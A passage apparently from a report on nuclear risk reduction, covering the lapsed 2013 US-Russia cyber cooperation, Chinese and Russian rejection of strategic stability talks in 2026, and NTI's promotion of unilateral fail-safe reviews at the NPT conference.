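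Russia and the United States had a modest version of such cooperation in 2013, with a working group, a direct line between senior officials and notifications of serious cyber incidents. It stopped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In April 2026, China's disarmament chief said his country had "no interest" in the strategic stability talks Washington was proposing, and a Russian deputy foreign minister later said the conditions for such a dialogue were lacking, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*. Each nuclear state can carry out a fail-safe review on its own, and NTI promoted the reviews on that basis at that year's conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
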